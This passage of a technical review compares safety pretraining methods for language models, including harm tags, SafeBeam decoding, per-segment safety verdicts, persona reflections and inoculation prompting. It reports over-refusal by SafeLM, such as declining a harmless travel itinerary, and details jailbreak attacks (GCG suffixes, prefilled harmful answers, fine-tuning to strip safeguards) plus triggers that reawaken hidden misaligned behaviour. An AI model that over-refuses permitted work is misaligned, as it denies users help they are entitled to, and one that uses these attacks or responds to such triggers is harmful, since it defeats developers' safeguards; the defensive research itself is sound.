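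A fixed threshold would avoid both problems in principle. The developer could, for example, drop every candidate above 2.5% and return a refusal if none remained. But if the warning does fade in untagged text, the threshold would have to fall as the answer got longer. Sam and colleagues describe a more limited method: generation stops if the model writes the harm tag, and the developer can show the user a stock refusal.

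SafeBeam also takes more compute than its description as "lightweight" suggests. Step 3 runs the model on every candidate, including those it then drops. With 10 beams and 10 continuations of each, the model processes 100 candidates for every token of the answer, compared with 10 in ordinary beam search and one in ordinary sampling.

### What Maini and colleagues found

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic text, and tested the models at three stages. When the base models had to complete the beginnings of harmful texts, the attack success rate was 44% after standard pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining. After instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, they report rates near zero for all models.

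The differences reappeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows attack success rates on four collections of harmful requests. The second row starts again from safe web text, and each later row adds to the training data of the row above it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only web text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
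| + rewritten versions of text scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| + refusals based on text scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| Safety pretraining with harm tags | About 8% |
| Standard pretraining, with tags only in instruction tuning | About 30% |

The rewritten text keeps the facts of a passage and explains what is harmful about it. The refusals are dialogues in which an assistant declines a request related to the original passage. A language model turned these dialogues into the moral education data, which consists of articles about why such requests are wrong.

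Training only on the safest text gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point rise could be noise if each figure comes from a single training run, but among the base models Sam and colleagues later tested, the one trained only on safe text was also the least safe under ordinary sampling.

The full recipe lowered the attack success rate by about 31 points compared with raw text. Rewriting, refusals and moral education account for about 19 of these points, and the last 12 came with the tags. These 12 points are the best available estimate of what tagging added, but they probably include the effect of SafeBeam too. Maini and colleagues do not make clear which decoding method produced the full recipe's rate of about 8%, but Li and colleagues consider the tags much less effective without SafeBeam.

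Even a direct comparison of SafeBeam with ordinary decoding would not isolate the effect of the tags. Sam and colleagues, who followed the same evaluation procedure, used 10 beams for SafeBeam and random sampling from the 10 most likely tokens for ordinary decoding. A safety-trained model's most likely reply to a harmful request is often a refusal, so beam search might find it more reliably than random sampling even without the tags. Running ordinary beam search on the same model would have separated the effect of the tags from the effect of beam search.

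The effect of harm tags on their own is also unclear, because none of the reported results covers pretraining on web text with only the tags added. The experiments on how many tags to insert all included the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The model might need that other data to learn what to write in place of a harmful answer.

Differences in training data also complicate the comparison between early and late tags. Maini and colleagues stress that the rate was almost four times as high when they introduced the tags only in instruction tuning, but that model had standard pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Compared with models trained on similar data without tags, late tags lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, and early tags lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%. Early tags still look better, especially in relative terms, but much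 of the fourfold gap comes from the other data. The early model also had tags in 10% of the safety examples used in its instruction tuning, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of tags in pretraining.

Among the models without tags, average accuracy on nine benchmarks of general ability was 42.8% for raw text and 42.9% with all three kinds of added data, although the GSM8K score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The comparison doesn't include a tagged model or any answers written with SafeBeam, so it doesn't show whether dropping half of the candidates makes ordinary answers worse.

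Maini and colleagues also tested 300 harmless requests that look harmful, and found no increase in refusals. But other groups found that SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, did refuse harmless requests. In Minder and colleagues' tests, it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models of the same size. When Li and colleagues asked it for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, it declined because the style was not "culturally appropriate". The instruction data seem mostly responsible. When Minder and colleagues applied their own instruction tuning to SafeLM's base model, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, though the attack success rate rose.

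### When to start

Sam and colleagues tested when to introduce this material, starting at 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. A fourth model trained only on safe text, which corresponds to starting at 100%. The team ran the experiment once with the harm tags and once with only the rewritten text and refusals.

The advantage of starting at 0% with SafeBeam held at all three stages of testing. With ordinary sampling, the later starts did best in base models and after instruction tuning, but starting at around 20% did best after benign fine-tuning.

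SafeBeam's advantage from an early start makes sense because the method depends on accurate tag probabilities, and a model that starts at 0% gets more training in predicting tags. It trains with the interventions for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for a model that starts at 60%. The amount of tagged text, rather than its timing, could therefore explain the result. The amount alone cannot explain the results for ordinary sampling, where a middle starting point did best.

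Sam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before safety training, because starting earlier could teach it shallow rules. Their error bands for ordinary sampling come from sampling the same models repeatedly, not from repeating pretraining, so small differences between starting points might not recur in a second training run.

Starting the interventions early helps SafeBeam with plain harmful requests, but apparently not with optimised attacks. Sam and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of seemingly random words that makes a model comply when added to a request. Under this attack, models using SafeBeam were much more robust when the interventions started at 20% or 60% than at 0%. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

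The researchers then examined how the models represent harm by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to tell 500 safe passages from 500 unsafe ones. Starting earlier made the two easier to separate, but only slightly without tags. The separation was clearest in the model trained on tagged text from the beginning.

This result is somewhat expected, because the probe read the model's final layer, which the model uses to predict the next token, and a model that predicts harm tags needs information about harm there. The clearest separation also didn't produce the safest behaviour under ordinary sampling, where starting later worked better. A model can evidently contain information that distinguishes harmful text and still produce such text, unless the decoding method uses that information.

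On ordinary harmless requests, starting early made the models slightly more willing to answer under standard sampling. With SafeBeam, it led to slightly more refusals, but a larger share of the answers were helpful, which Sam and colleagues attribute to more accurate tags. Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks ranged from 37.2% for the 0% start to 35.6% for the 60% start.

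### A verdict after every segment

Li and colleagues try to get the benefit of a predicted tag without a special decoding method. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, labels safe text as well as harmful text, and puts each label directly after the words it describes:

1. The developer splits each document into segments of up to 100 words, normally at the ends of sentences.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small safety classifier, judges each segment.
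3. The developer inserts the verdict after the segment. It reads "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent".
4. After an unsafe verdict, the developer also inserts the token that normally ends a text.

The whole Mill Street post would fit in one segment, so the model would read the post followed by a verdict. During generation, the model writes its own verdict after each segment and stops if the verdict is "Unsafe". It may already have written part of a harmful answer before it stops. In one example, the attackers had started an answer about breaking into a car, and the model added a line of muddled text about a wedge before it judged the answer unsafe and stopped.

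Verdicts appear at regular positions, and safe text gets its own verdict, so the model cannot infer anything from a missing one. This avoids a problem with SafeLM's training data, where a long stretch without tags is a sign of safety. The regular verdicts also train the model to judge text throughout pretraining, including many cases where nothing is wrong.

Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned on instructions and refusals. The training data included verdicts during pretraining, fine-tuning, both or neither. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests under three attacks. In the prefilled-answer attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. The other two attacks use GCG, one on requests from DirectHarm4 and the other on requests from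 AdvBench.

| Verdicts added in | Prefilled answers | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from verdicts in post-training. Adding them to pretraining as well more than halved the remaining attack success rate on prefilled answers, but adding them only to pretraining did not help the instruction-tuned model. They had worked in the base model, lowering its attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9% when it was given harmful texts to complete, but instruction tuning on data without verdicts apparently taught the model to stop writing them.

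Figures from different papers aren't directly comparable. The base model without verdicts had a rate of 9.9%, lower than the 11% that Maini and colleagues reported for safety pretraining on the same prompts, but the training text and the length of training differed, and the judging may have as well.

Li and colleagues also attacked SafeLM, which complied with 60.9% of requests with prefilled answers, 24.9% of DirectHarm4 requests and 23.6% of AdvBench requests. It was hardly more robust than their own model without verdicts, except on AdvBench. These tests appear to have used ordinary decoding, so they suggest that SafeLM's pretraining alone gives little protection against strong attacks, but they do not measure how much SafeBeam would have helped.

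The verdicts did not make the model noticeably worse at other tasks. It averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 47.6% for the model without verdicts, and was slightly better at following instructions. It caught 91.2% of harmful responses, compared with 80.4% for the model given verdicts only in post-training, but raised a few more false alarms.

More frequent verdicts seem to help. In smaller models with 360 million parameters, compliance with prefilled answers was 21.2% with a verdict every 100 words, 27.0% with one every 200, 39.4% with one every 300 and 33.0% with one every 1,000. Compliance did not rise steadily as verdicts became rarer, but a verdict every 100 words gave the best result under all three attacks.

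Li and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs and symptoms, and their results support judging safe text. The models learned facts such as which drug causes heart failure, but the researchers removed statements that start from a harmful symptom and name a drug that causes it. When given the start of an answer, a model trained on this filtered data still gave the harmful answer to 30.6% of requests for such a drug, because it had worked out the reverse direction from harmless facts. Adding verdicts in both pretraining and post-training cut the rate to 7.6%, while with verdicts in post-training alone it was 44.2%. This world is far simpler than real text, but it illustrates how a model can learn to do harm from passages that no classifier would tag.

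The model can easily lose its tendency to write verdicts if someone else controls the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues first assumed that the company running the model mixes about 30 of its own examples into a customer's training data and prompts the model to begin each reply with a verdict. With these two precautions, attack success was 0% after benign fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, it rose to 20.8% and 79.5%.

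The benefit of starting in pretraining may also shrink in larger models. Adding verdicts in both pretraining and post-training produced the most robust model at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But with verdicts only in post-training, the ability to recognise harm improved rapidly with model size. Li and colleagues suggest that developers of larger models could add verdicts to only the last part of the pretraining corpus and keep much of the benefit.

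### Written reflections

A verdict records that a passage is harmful but not why. Minder and colleagues' Synthetic Persona Pretraining adds moral reflections, which are comments in the voice of the assistant the model is meant to become. A language model writes each comment from a constitution, a numbered list of principles for the assistant, and cites the principles that apply. It receives only the part of the document that comes before the comment. After the insult in the Mill Street post, it might write that nine months is a long time to wait, but that the assistant would rather criticise the delay than the people behind it.

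A special token before each comment marks the change of speaker, and the same token later introduces the assistant's replies to users. The model trains on both the documents and the comments. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text. In post-training, the model learns from conversations in which the assistant reflects in the same voice as the comments.

Minder and colleagues tested timing with better control than Sam and colleagues did, because two of their models trained on exactly the same tokens. One, with 3 billion parameters, trained on the comments throughout pretraining. The other got them only in the final stage, where it was given the annotated documents a second time but trained only on the comments. A third model trained on the comments at both points, a fourth had standard pretraining, and a fifth was pretrained with harmful documents filtered out.

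The effect of timing depended on the test. In moral dilemmas where one of two options involved a risky behaviour such as deception, the model that started early chose that option 19 percentage points less often than the one that started late. It was also 14 points more accurate on hard questions about the constitution. But the late model was at least as good at resisting attempts to make it fulfil harmful requests, and both resisted them better than the models trained on standard or filtered data.

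In a 1.7-billion-parameter version trained on 100 billion tokens, the early model's advantage was smaller, about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the hard questions. This suggests that small experiments could miss some of the benefit, though two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. For the dilemmas and the constitution, the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, because models this small often didn't pick one when they wrote freely. The results therefore show which answer a model gives the highest probability, not what it would write in a conversation. None of them measures abusive language in ordinary output.

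As with the verdicts, post-training has to match pretraining. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers from public datasets instead of answers in the assistant's voice, the early model lost its advantage on the dilemmas. Some of what it learned in pretraining survived other changes to the post-training data. When they removed every conversation that cited a particular principle, the early model still cited that principle 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the model with standard pretraining never cited it.

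The researchers also varied the comments in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Commenting on both harmful and harmless documents worked better than commenting on only one kind. Neutral summaries and third-person comments left the model's knowledge of the constitution close to that of a standard model. The result was similar when harmful documents stayed in the input but the model was trained to predict only the comments on them. This is some evidence that learning to predict harmful text is itself useful when a comment accompanies it, although it comes from one small model.

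After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across all the models. The early start gave no clear protection against this, but the early model kept its lead on the dilemmas and the constitution. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data brought the success rate back down to about 2% for every model, including the one with standard pretraining.

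## What the model writes when no tag is given, and after fine-tuning

A model trained with tags learns to tell clean text from toxic text, but the tags don't change how much of each the corpus contains. When the prompt has no tag, the model has to infer which kind of text it is continuing, and sometimes it infers that the text is toxic. It can therefore write as much abuse by default as a model trained without tags.

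### Why tagging alone need not clean up untagged output

Without a tag, the probability of a text is an average over the tags it could have had, weighted by how common each tag is:

*p*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*c*) *p*(*x* | *c*)

In the earlier example, 4% of the text was toxic. An insult followed "whoever planned this is a" 0.21% of the time after the clean token and 50% after the toxic token. Without a tag, the rate is therefore 0.96 × 0.21% + 0.04 × 50% = 2.2%, the same as after standard pretraining.

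Toxic text contributes 2.0 of those 2.2 percentage points, so even a model that never wrote an insult after the clean token would write one 2% of the time when given no tag.

The weights also depend on the prompt, by Bayes' rule:

*p*(toxic | prompt) = *p*(toxic) × *p*(prompt | toxic) / *p*(prompt)

If the text before the phrase is more common in toxic segments than in clean ones, the model gives the toxic tag more weight, and an insult becomes more likely. The figures below assume that this earlier text changes only that weight, not how often an insult follows each tag.

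| How common the opening is in toxic text, relative to clean text | Implied weight of the toxic tag | Probability of an insult |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as common | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Equally common | 4% | 2.2% |
| 10 times as common | 29% | 15% |
| 100 times as common | 81% | 40% |

Someone who wants the model to write abuse doesn't need access to the toxic tag, because an abusive prompt has much the same effect. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Steerable by Design* using a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model continue the text as it would a Reddit post, so whoever writes the prompt also controls the implied tag.

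When the developer supplies the clean tag, the weights no longer affect the result, so the probability of an insult is 0.21% in every row of the table. Real models are less well protected. Korbak and colleagues' model still produced some abuse in response to an abusive prompt, even with the good token.

The formula applies to a model that has learned the frequencies in its corpus and was trained on some untagged text. If every training text had a tag, the loss doesn't determine what the model does without one. It might do better or worse than 2.2%, and its general ability might also suffer.

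### Ways to keep untagged output clean

The developer can decide which texts the model reads without a tag, and these texts largely determine what it writes when no tag is given. The table shows what a model would learn in the insult example if it matched its training data perfectly.

| Training scheme | What the model reads without a tag | Probability of an insult by default |
|---|---|---|
| Tag everything | Nothing | Undetermined |
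| Leave 1% of text untagged at random | A sample of the whole corpus | 2.2% |
| Tag only toxic text | Clean text | 0.21% |
| Tag only toxic text, but miss a tenth of it | Clean text and some toxic text | 0.41% |
| End with ordinary untagged text | The usual mix | 2.2% |
| End with clean untagged text | Clean text | 0.21%, if the phase is long enough |

Always supplying the clean tag avoids the problem without changing the training data. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the tag to every request. But if it publishes the weights, other people can leave the tag out, perhaps without knowing it exists. The company also has to make sure the tag still works in long conversations and after any later training.

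Leaving randomly chosen text untagged helps the model write competently without a tag, but it also teaches the model that untagged text is sometimes abusive. The better the model learns this, the closer its default behavior gets to that of a model with standard pretraining.

Tagging only toxic text is more promising because the missing tag then works like a clean tag. The untagged text is what a filter with the same threshold would have kept, so without a tag the model can at best be as clean as a filtered model. Any advantage over filtering would have to come from what the model learns from the tagged text. INST and MEDA came close to this scheme, leaving only a tenth of the toxic chunks unlabelled, but without a label they were still more toxic than the filtered models.

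The tag also has to come before the toxic text. Maini and colleagues scatter their tags through unsafe passages, most of which therefore begin without one, so the absence of a tag at the start of a reply is very weak evidence about what follows.

A final training phase without tags gives the model recent practice with the kind of input it will get from users. The choice of text matters as much as the absence of tags, because the model learns to write clean text by default if this phase uses clean text, but returns to its ordinary behaviour if the phase uses ordinary text. However, training on clean text at the end is also a form of filtering, and it might reduce toxicity even if the earlier text had never been tagged.

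### Metadata conditioning and its tag-free phase

Gao and colleagues used this kind of ending in a method they call metadata conditioning then cooldown. They trained the model with web addresses, then left the addresses out for the last 10% of pretraining. This last part continued from the same weights, optimiser state and learning-rate schedule, but used new documents.

The final part of training repaired the damage from always supplying an address, which was concentrated in a few of the ten benchmarks. That damage had lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, from 64.8% to 37.2%, but accuracy on PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks, only from 74.3% to 72.9%. A missing tag can evidently hurt a model much more on some tasks than on others.

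Gao and colleagues found that mixing the same share of plain documents in throughout training worked nearly as well as putting them last, with an average of 56.4% compared with 56.7%. A plain phase of 20% worked about as well as one of 10%, but 30% lowered the average to 56.2%. These differences are small, although three versions of the standard model that differed only in the last 10% of their data varied by just 0.1 points.

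The addresses still steered the model after the plain phase. Wikipedia's address made the model's output much less toxic, judging by Detoxify's scores for 4,096 texts written after the address and 4,096 written without it.

This result doesn't show that the phase makes default output cleaner, and Gao and colleagues don't claim it does. Wikipedia supplied only 0.26% of the documents in their corpus, so its clean prose barely affects the model's average output when no tag is given. The last 10% of training also used ordinary web text, which the researchers had not selected for low toxicity.

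### Tags in a separate channel

Castillo and colleagues try to stop the prompt from acting as a tag. Their models have a decoder, which reads and writes text like an ordinary language model, and an encoder, which reads only tags. The decoder can use the encoder's output, but the text cannot change that output.

The tags describe topics and styles rather than toxicity. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. The researchers applied one to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and started with 65,536 features. They discarded features that were too rare, too common or inconsistent, and used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to judge consistency. After merging similar features and selecting the most useful groups, they had 844 tags for their larger model.

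Each segment of about 256 tokens gets up to 48 tags for features that are present and up to 48 for features that are absent. The researchers also swapped the continuations at 15% of segment boundaries, so that the text jumped from one document to another. The earlier text helps little in predicting what comes next there, so the model has to rely on the tags.

Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on 54 billion tokens of educational web pages, repeated to a total of about 500 billion. A 412-million-parameter version was trained on 9.8 billion tokens, along with ordinary models of similar size on the same data.

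#### Output without supplied tags

When nobody supplies tags, the model predicts its own. After each segment, it estimates how likely each feature is to appear in the next segment, then uses the most likely features as positive tags and the least likely as negative ones. Castillo and colleagues prove that these predicted tags cannot lower the loss below the best that an ordinary model could reach, because they contain no information that isn't already in the text.

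When no tag is given, the separate channel has the same weakness as a control token because the prompt determines the tags. Choosing only the most likely features might keep a rare feature such as abuse out of replies to polite prompts, but an abusive prompt would make it likely. The researchers did not measure toxicity in either case.

AxBench tests steering by pairing concepts, such as rental services or mortgages, with unrelated instructions. A language model then rates from 0 to 2 how clearly each reply incorporates the concept. With its own predicted tags, Mancelle-3B averaged 0.27 over 100 concepts, about the same as other models without steering. It averaged 1.31 when the supplied tags completely replaced the predicted ones, but only 0.37 at a setting halfway between the two. The developer therefore needs almost full control of the tags to change the output much.

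The channel also seems to make the default model less capable. On a combined score for knowledge, reasoning and programming, Mancelle-3B got 0.317, compared with 0.338 for Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model that the researchers gave similar instruction tuning. They attribute the gap to training Mancelle-3B on the same documents nearly ten times. Repetition alone seems unlikely to explain it, because the 412-million-parameter model scored 0.154, while an ordinary model of almost the same size got 0.221 after the same number of training steps on the same documents.

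#### Hostile prompts

The attackers tried to make each model drop the concept while still writing fluently. One attack searches for a suffix to add to the user's instruction, trying up to eight per concept. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the suffix. The third has access to the weights and optimises four vectors that don't have to match real words. The table shows concept scores before and after each attack, averaged over 50 concepts.

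| Model and steering method | Suffix search | Trained attacker | Optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, tags supplied | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a concept in the prompt | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, concept in the prompt | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, concept in the prompt | 1.22 → 0.24 | 1.20 → 0.35 | 1.22 → 0.41 |

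Steering through the prompt worked well until an attacker wrote in the same prompt. Steering through the separate channel weakened much less, although the fine-tuned Pythia still had the highest score after the suffix search. Castillo and colleagues think this comparison favours Pythia, because its training and test instructions followed the same template.

The comparison is better controlled in the smaller models. After the attacks on its input, the model with a tag channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while no steering method on the ordinary models ended above 0.93.

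The channel does not protect against someone who can alter the model's internal state. When the attacker could also write vectors directly into 14 layers, Mancelle-3B's score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. The scores are approximate, since human raters matched the judge's concept score in only 60% of cases, though they agreed with each other in only 54%.

These results apply to a model with a fixed set of supplied tags, which the prompt could not alter. They are weak evidence about how a model that chooses its own tags would respond to hostile prompts. The attackers were also trying to remove something the developer had added, while someone who wants abusive text would be trying to bring back something the developer had suppressed.

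The researchers tested steering the model away from a concept, but not against an attacker. Reversing the concept's tags worked better than the alternatives. Describing in words what to avoid made the concept more prominent. A developer who wants to suppress insults should therefore set the tags directly and not rely on a sentence such as "no insults".

### Labels for bad behaviour in fine-tuning

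Researchers have also used labels to keep unwanted behaviour out of a finished model while fine-tuning it on flawed data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour before the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a label on the examples, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every example began with an instruction to speak Spanish as its label, the model later answered in English by default but often still used capitals. The label also made the model learn the capitals less well.

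Another experiment resembles tagging only toxic text. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When neither half was labeled, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half was labeled, with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

The method also works on more serious problems. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express hostile views on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this side effect by adding to the training examples a prompt that described the assistant as malicious. The same prompt worked for two other datasets that cause the side effect. The models still wrote insecure code, presumably because the prompt described malice rather than programming errors.

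The researchers think the label works by making the bad behaviour more predictable. If a model is told to speak Spanish, a Spanish answer is already likely, so training on that answer should do little to change the model's general habits. An irrelevant label and one that mentioned code but not its flaws both failed to prevent the hostile views, which fits this explanation.

Tan and colleagues also found that various system prompts (hidden instructions placed before a conversation) brought the hostile views back, including some prompts that had not appeared in training and did not ask for such views. We would expect this from the mixture formula, since a prompt that resembles the label raises the weight of the text that came with it.

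It can be hard to predict which related prompts will trigger the bad behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites an experiment in which sentences with the same form as the training label triggered it even when they meant the opposite. This weakness matters in practice because, according to the paper, Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

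### A new word as the label

Africa and Holmes replace the English label with a word that users cannot type:

1. They add a new token to the vocabulary and train only its vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behaviour. The rest of the model stays fixed.
2. They fine-tune the model on bad examples, with the new token as the entire system prompt. Clean examples with other prompts make up half of the data.
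3. They delete the token's vectors before releasing the model.

The tests used three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, and datasets of reckless advice and of odd tastes in art, which also cause wider misbehaviour in models trained on them. The baseline used an English label and clean examples. When a user typed the English label, the baseline models gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in the informative tests. With the new word, the rate was at most 8%. The two methods performed about equally well when the user typed no label.

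Deleting the token is not enough by itself. When the researchers started the token as a copy of the word "thing" and skipped the separate training in step 1, typed text that looked like the token could still bring the behaviour back after the token was deleted. The training in step 1 apparently moves the token further from anything a user can type. On two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could still find strings that partly worked.

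The harassment results are the most relevant to toxicity, and they are poor. The table gives harassment scores from 0 to 100 for the fine-tuned models' replies.

| Model | Ordinary prompts: no label in training | Ordinary prompts: English label | Ordinary prompts: new word | Prompts asking for harassment: English label | Prompts asking for harassment: new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 |
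| Gemma | 22.8 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 54.2 |
| OLMo | 8.8 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 26.4 | 40.6 |

With ordinary prompts, both labels helped Qwen and Gemma a little but made OLMo worse. When the prompt asked for harassment, the new word did much worse than the English label. This may be partly because Qwen and OLMo already wrote harassment when asked, with scores of 59 and 65 before fine-tuning. That cannot explain the result for Gemma, which had scored only 13.

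Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides bad behaviour behind an input that users can't reach, rather than removing it from the model. Hiding works less well for behaviour that a model can already produce from a plain request.

### How far this carries over to pretraining

The Spanish and French experiment is the closest match to pretraining. It supports the idea that labelling only the unwanted text can reduce how much of it the model writes when no tag is given, provided the unlabelled text contains examples of what to write instead.

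The experiment in which every answer was in Spanish is a weaker guide to pretraining, because GPT-4.1 already answered in English before fine-tuning and could return to it when the label was removed. A model at the start of pretraining has no earlier behaviour, so its default has to come from the training text. If all of that text is labelled toxic, the model has no clean behaviour to learn.

The meaning of a label probably matters less in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because pretraining gives a model billions of tokens in which to learn what the label stands for. Gao and colleagues found that random strings used as labels in pretraining improved benchmark scores as much as real web addresses did. Fine-tuning leaves little time to learn a new label, so the label has to make sense to the model already.

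These leaks seem likely to occur with toxicity tags too. Deleting a toxic token from the vocabulary prevents users from supplying it, but pretraining also associates that token with slurs, threats and angry forum posts, which anyone can type. Africa and Holmes mention that O'Brien and colleagues tested a special token for unwanted text in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and found that nearby cues in the context could reactivate the behaviour.

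### Fine-tuning a tagged model

Fine-tuning a tagged model on untagged data adds a tag-free phase of training. If the new data are abusive, the model will write abusive text by default, whatever the tags did earlier. Harmless data should in principle make abusive language rarer by default, but they can still weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Models trained with Maini and colleagues' harm tags resisted the effects of benign fine-tuning better than models without them, although special decoding may have contributed.

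The newer experiments don't settle whether control through tags survives such training. Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with training after pretraining. Castillo and colleagues kept supplying tags throughout instruction tuning, and in 29% of the conversations the replies deliberately included an unrelated concept. Because these concepts were random, they did not train the model to predict tags for the start of those replies, in order to protect its default behavior. They did not test what happens when someone else continues training without the tag channel.

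Li and colleagues' results suggest that this omission matters, because their model lost the benefit of the verdicts it learned in pretraining when its instruction data contained no verdicts. A developer who wants to rely on tags should therefore include them in the fine-tuning data, then measure toxicity again with and without the clean tag.

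## Tagging compared with removing, masking or rewriting the text

Instead of tagging toxic text, a developer can filter it out, or leave it in the corpus unlabelled and suppress toxic output after pretraining. The developer can also mask the loss on toxic text, so that the model processes it as context but isn't trained to produce it, or have another model rewrite it politely. Tagging is worth the trouble only if it does something that these methods don't.

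### Adding toxic text without tags

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of unlabeled toxic text in pretraining. They trained each model, using the OLMo-1B architecture, on the same amount of C4 and added enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the training text.

The models trained on more 4chan data generally produced more abuse, but steering suppressed it more effectively in those models. The researchers steered each model using the 30 attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose activity best separated toxic text from harmless text. They shifted that activity away from toxicity while the model generated text. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on Gehman and colleagues' prompts and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

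| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | Gehman and colleagues' prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Weak steering barely changed the loss, yet it made the model trained partly on 4chan less than half as toxic on ToxiGen as the steered C4 model. Strong steering gave the 4chan model very low toxicity scores but nearly doubled its perplexity. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and rose again at higher shares.

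Li and colleagues attribute this to how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so a rare concept ends up overlapping with unrelated ones, and steering against the rare concept disturbs the others too. Training on more toxic examples should make the model's representation of toxicity more separate. In support of this, simple classifiers that read individual attention heads to detect toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan data, and more of that model's heads were especially good at detecting toxicity.

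The benefit depends on the training method used after pretraining. With 10% 4chan data, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought the ToxiGen score to 27.5 instead of 38.9. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning brought it to 37.6 instead of 39.3, a very small difference.

The researchers also compared their models with models trained using MEDA and INST, the two kinds of written label. INST scored 19.0 on ToxiGen but 30.1 on Gehman and colleagues' prompts, barely better than the untagged C4 model. The 4chan model with weak steering did better than INST on both. The researchers do not specify whether the labelled models were trained on any 4chan text. If they were trained only on C4, they had very little toxic text to learn the labels from. A fairer test would tag the training mixture that includes 4chan and then apply the same steering.

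These results are good evidence that a model can learn something useful from toxic text, even without tags. But without steering, the model's output is more toxic than if the developer had left 4chan out of the training data, and anyone with the weights can switch the steering off.

### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Standard pretraining uses each token twice. The model learns to predict it, and then reads it as context for predicting later tokens. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separate the two. Their method, SLUNG, keeps toxic tokens in the context but changes the loss for predicting them:

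selective loss = −Σ(ordinary tokens) log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens) − Σ(toxic tokens) *f*(*x*ᵢ)

In the masked version, *f* is 0, so the model gets no training in predicting toxic tokens. In the penalised version, *f* is log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)), the unlikelihood loss that Korbak and colleagues tested.

The Mill Street post shows how a model can learn from an insult without being trained to predict it. The loss excludes the second sentence, but the model still processes it before predicting "Take the ferry until then". If the next post in the thread is "There's no need to be rude", recognising the insult helps the model predict that reply. Training on the harmless text that follows an insult therefore improves the model's representation of abuse. The method presumably teaches little when nothing harmless follows, as in a thread that is abusive to the end.

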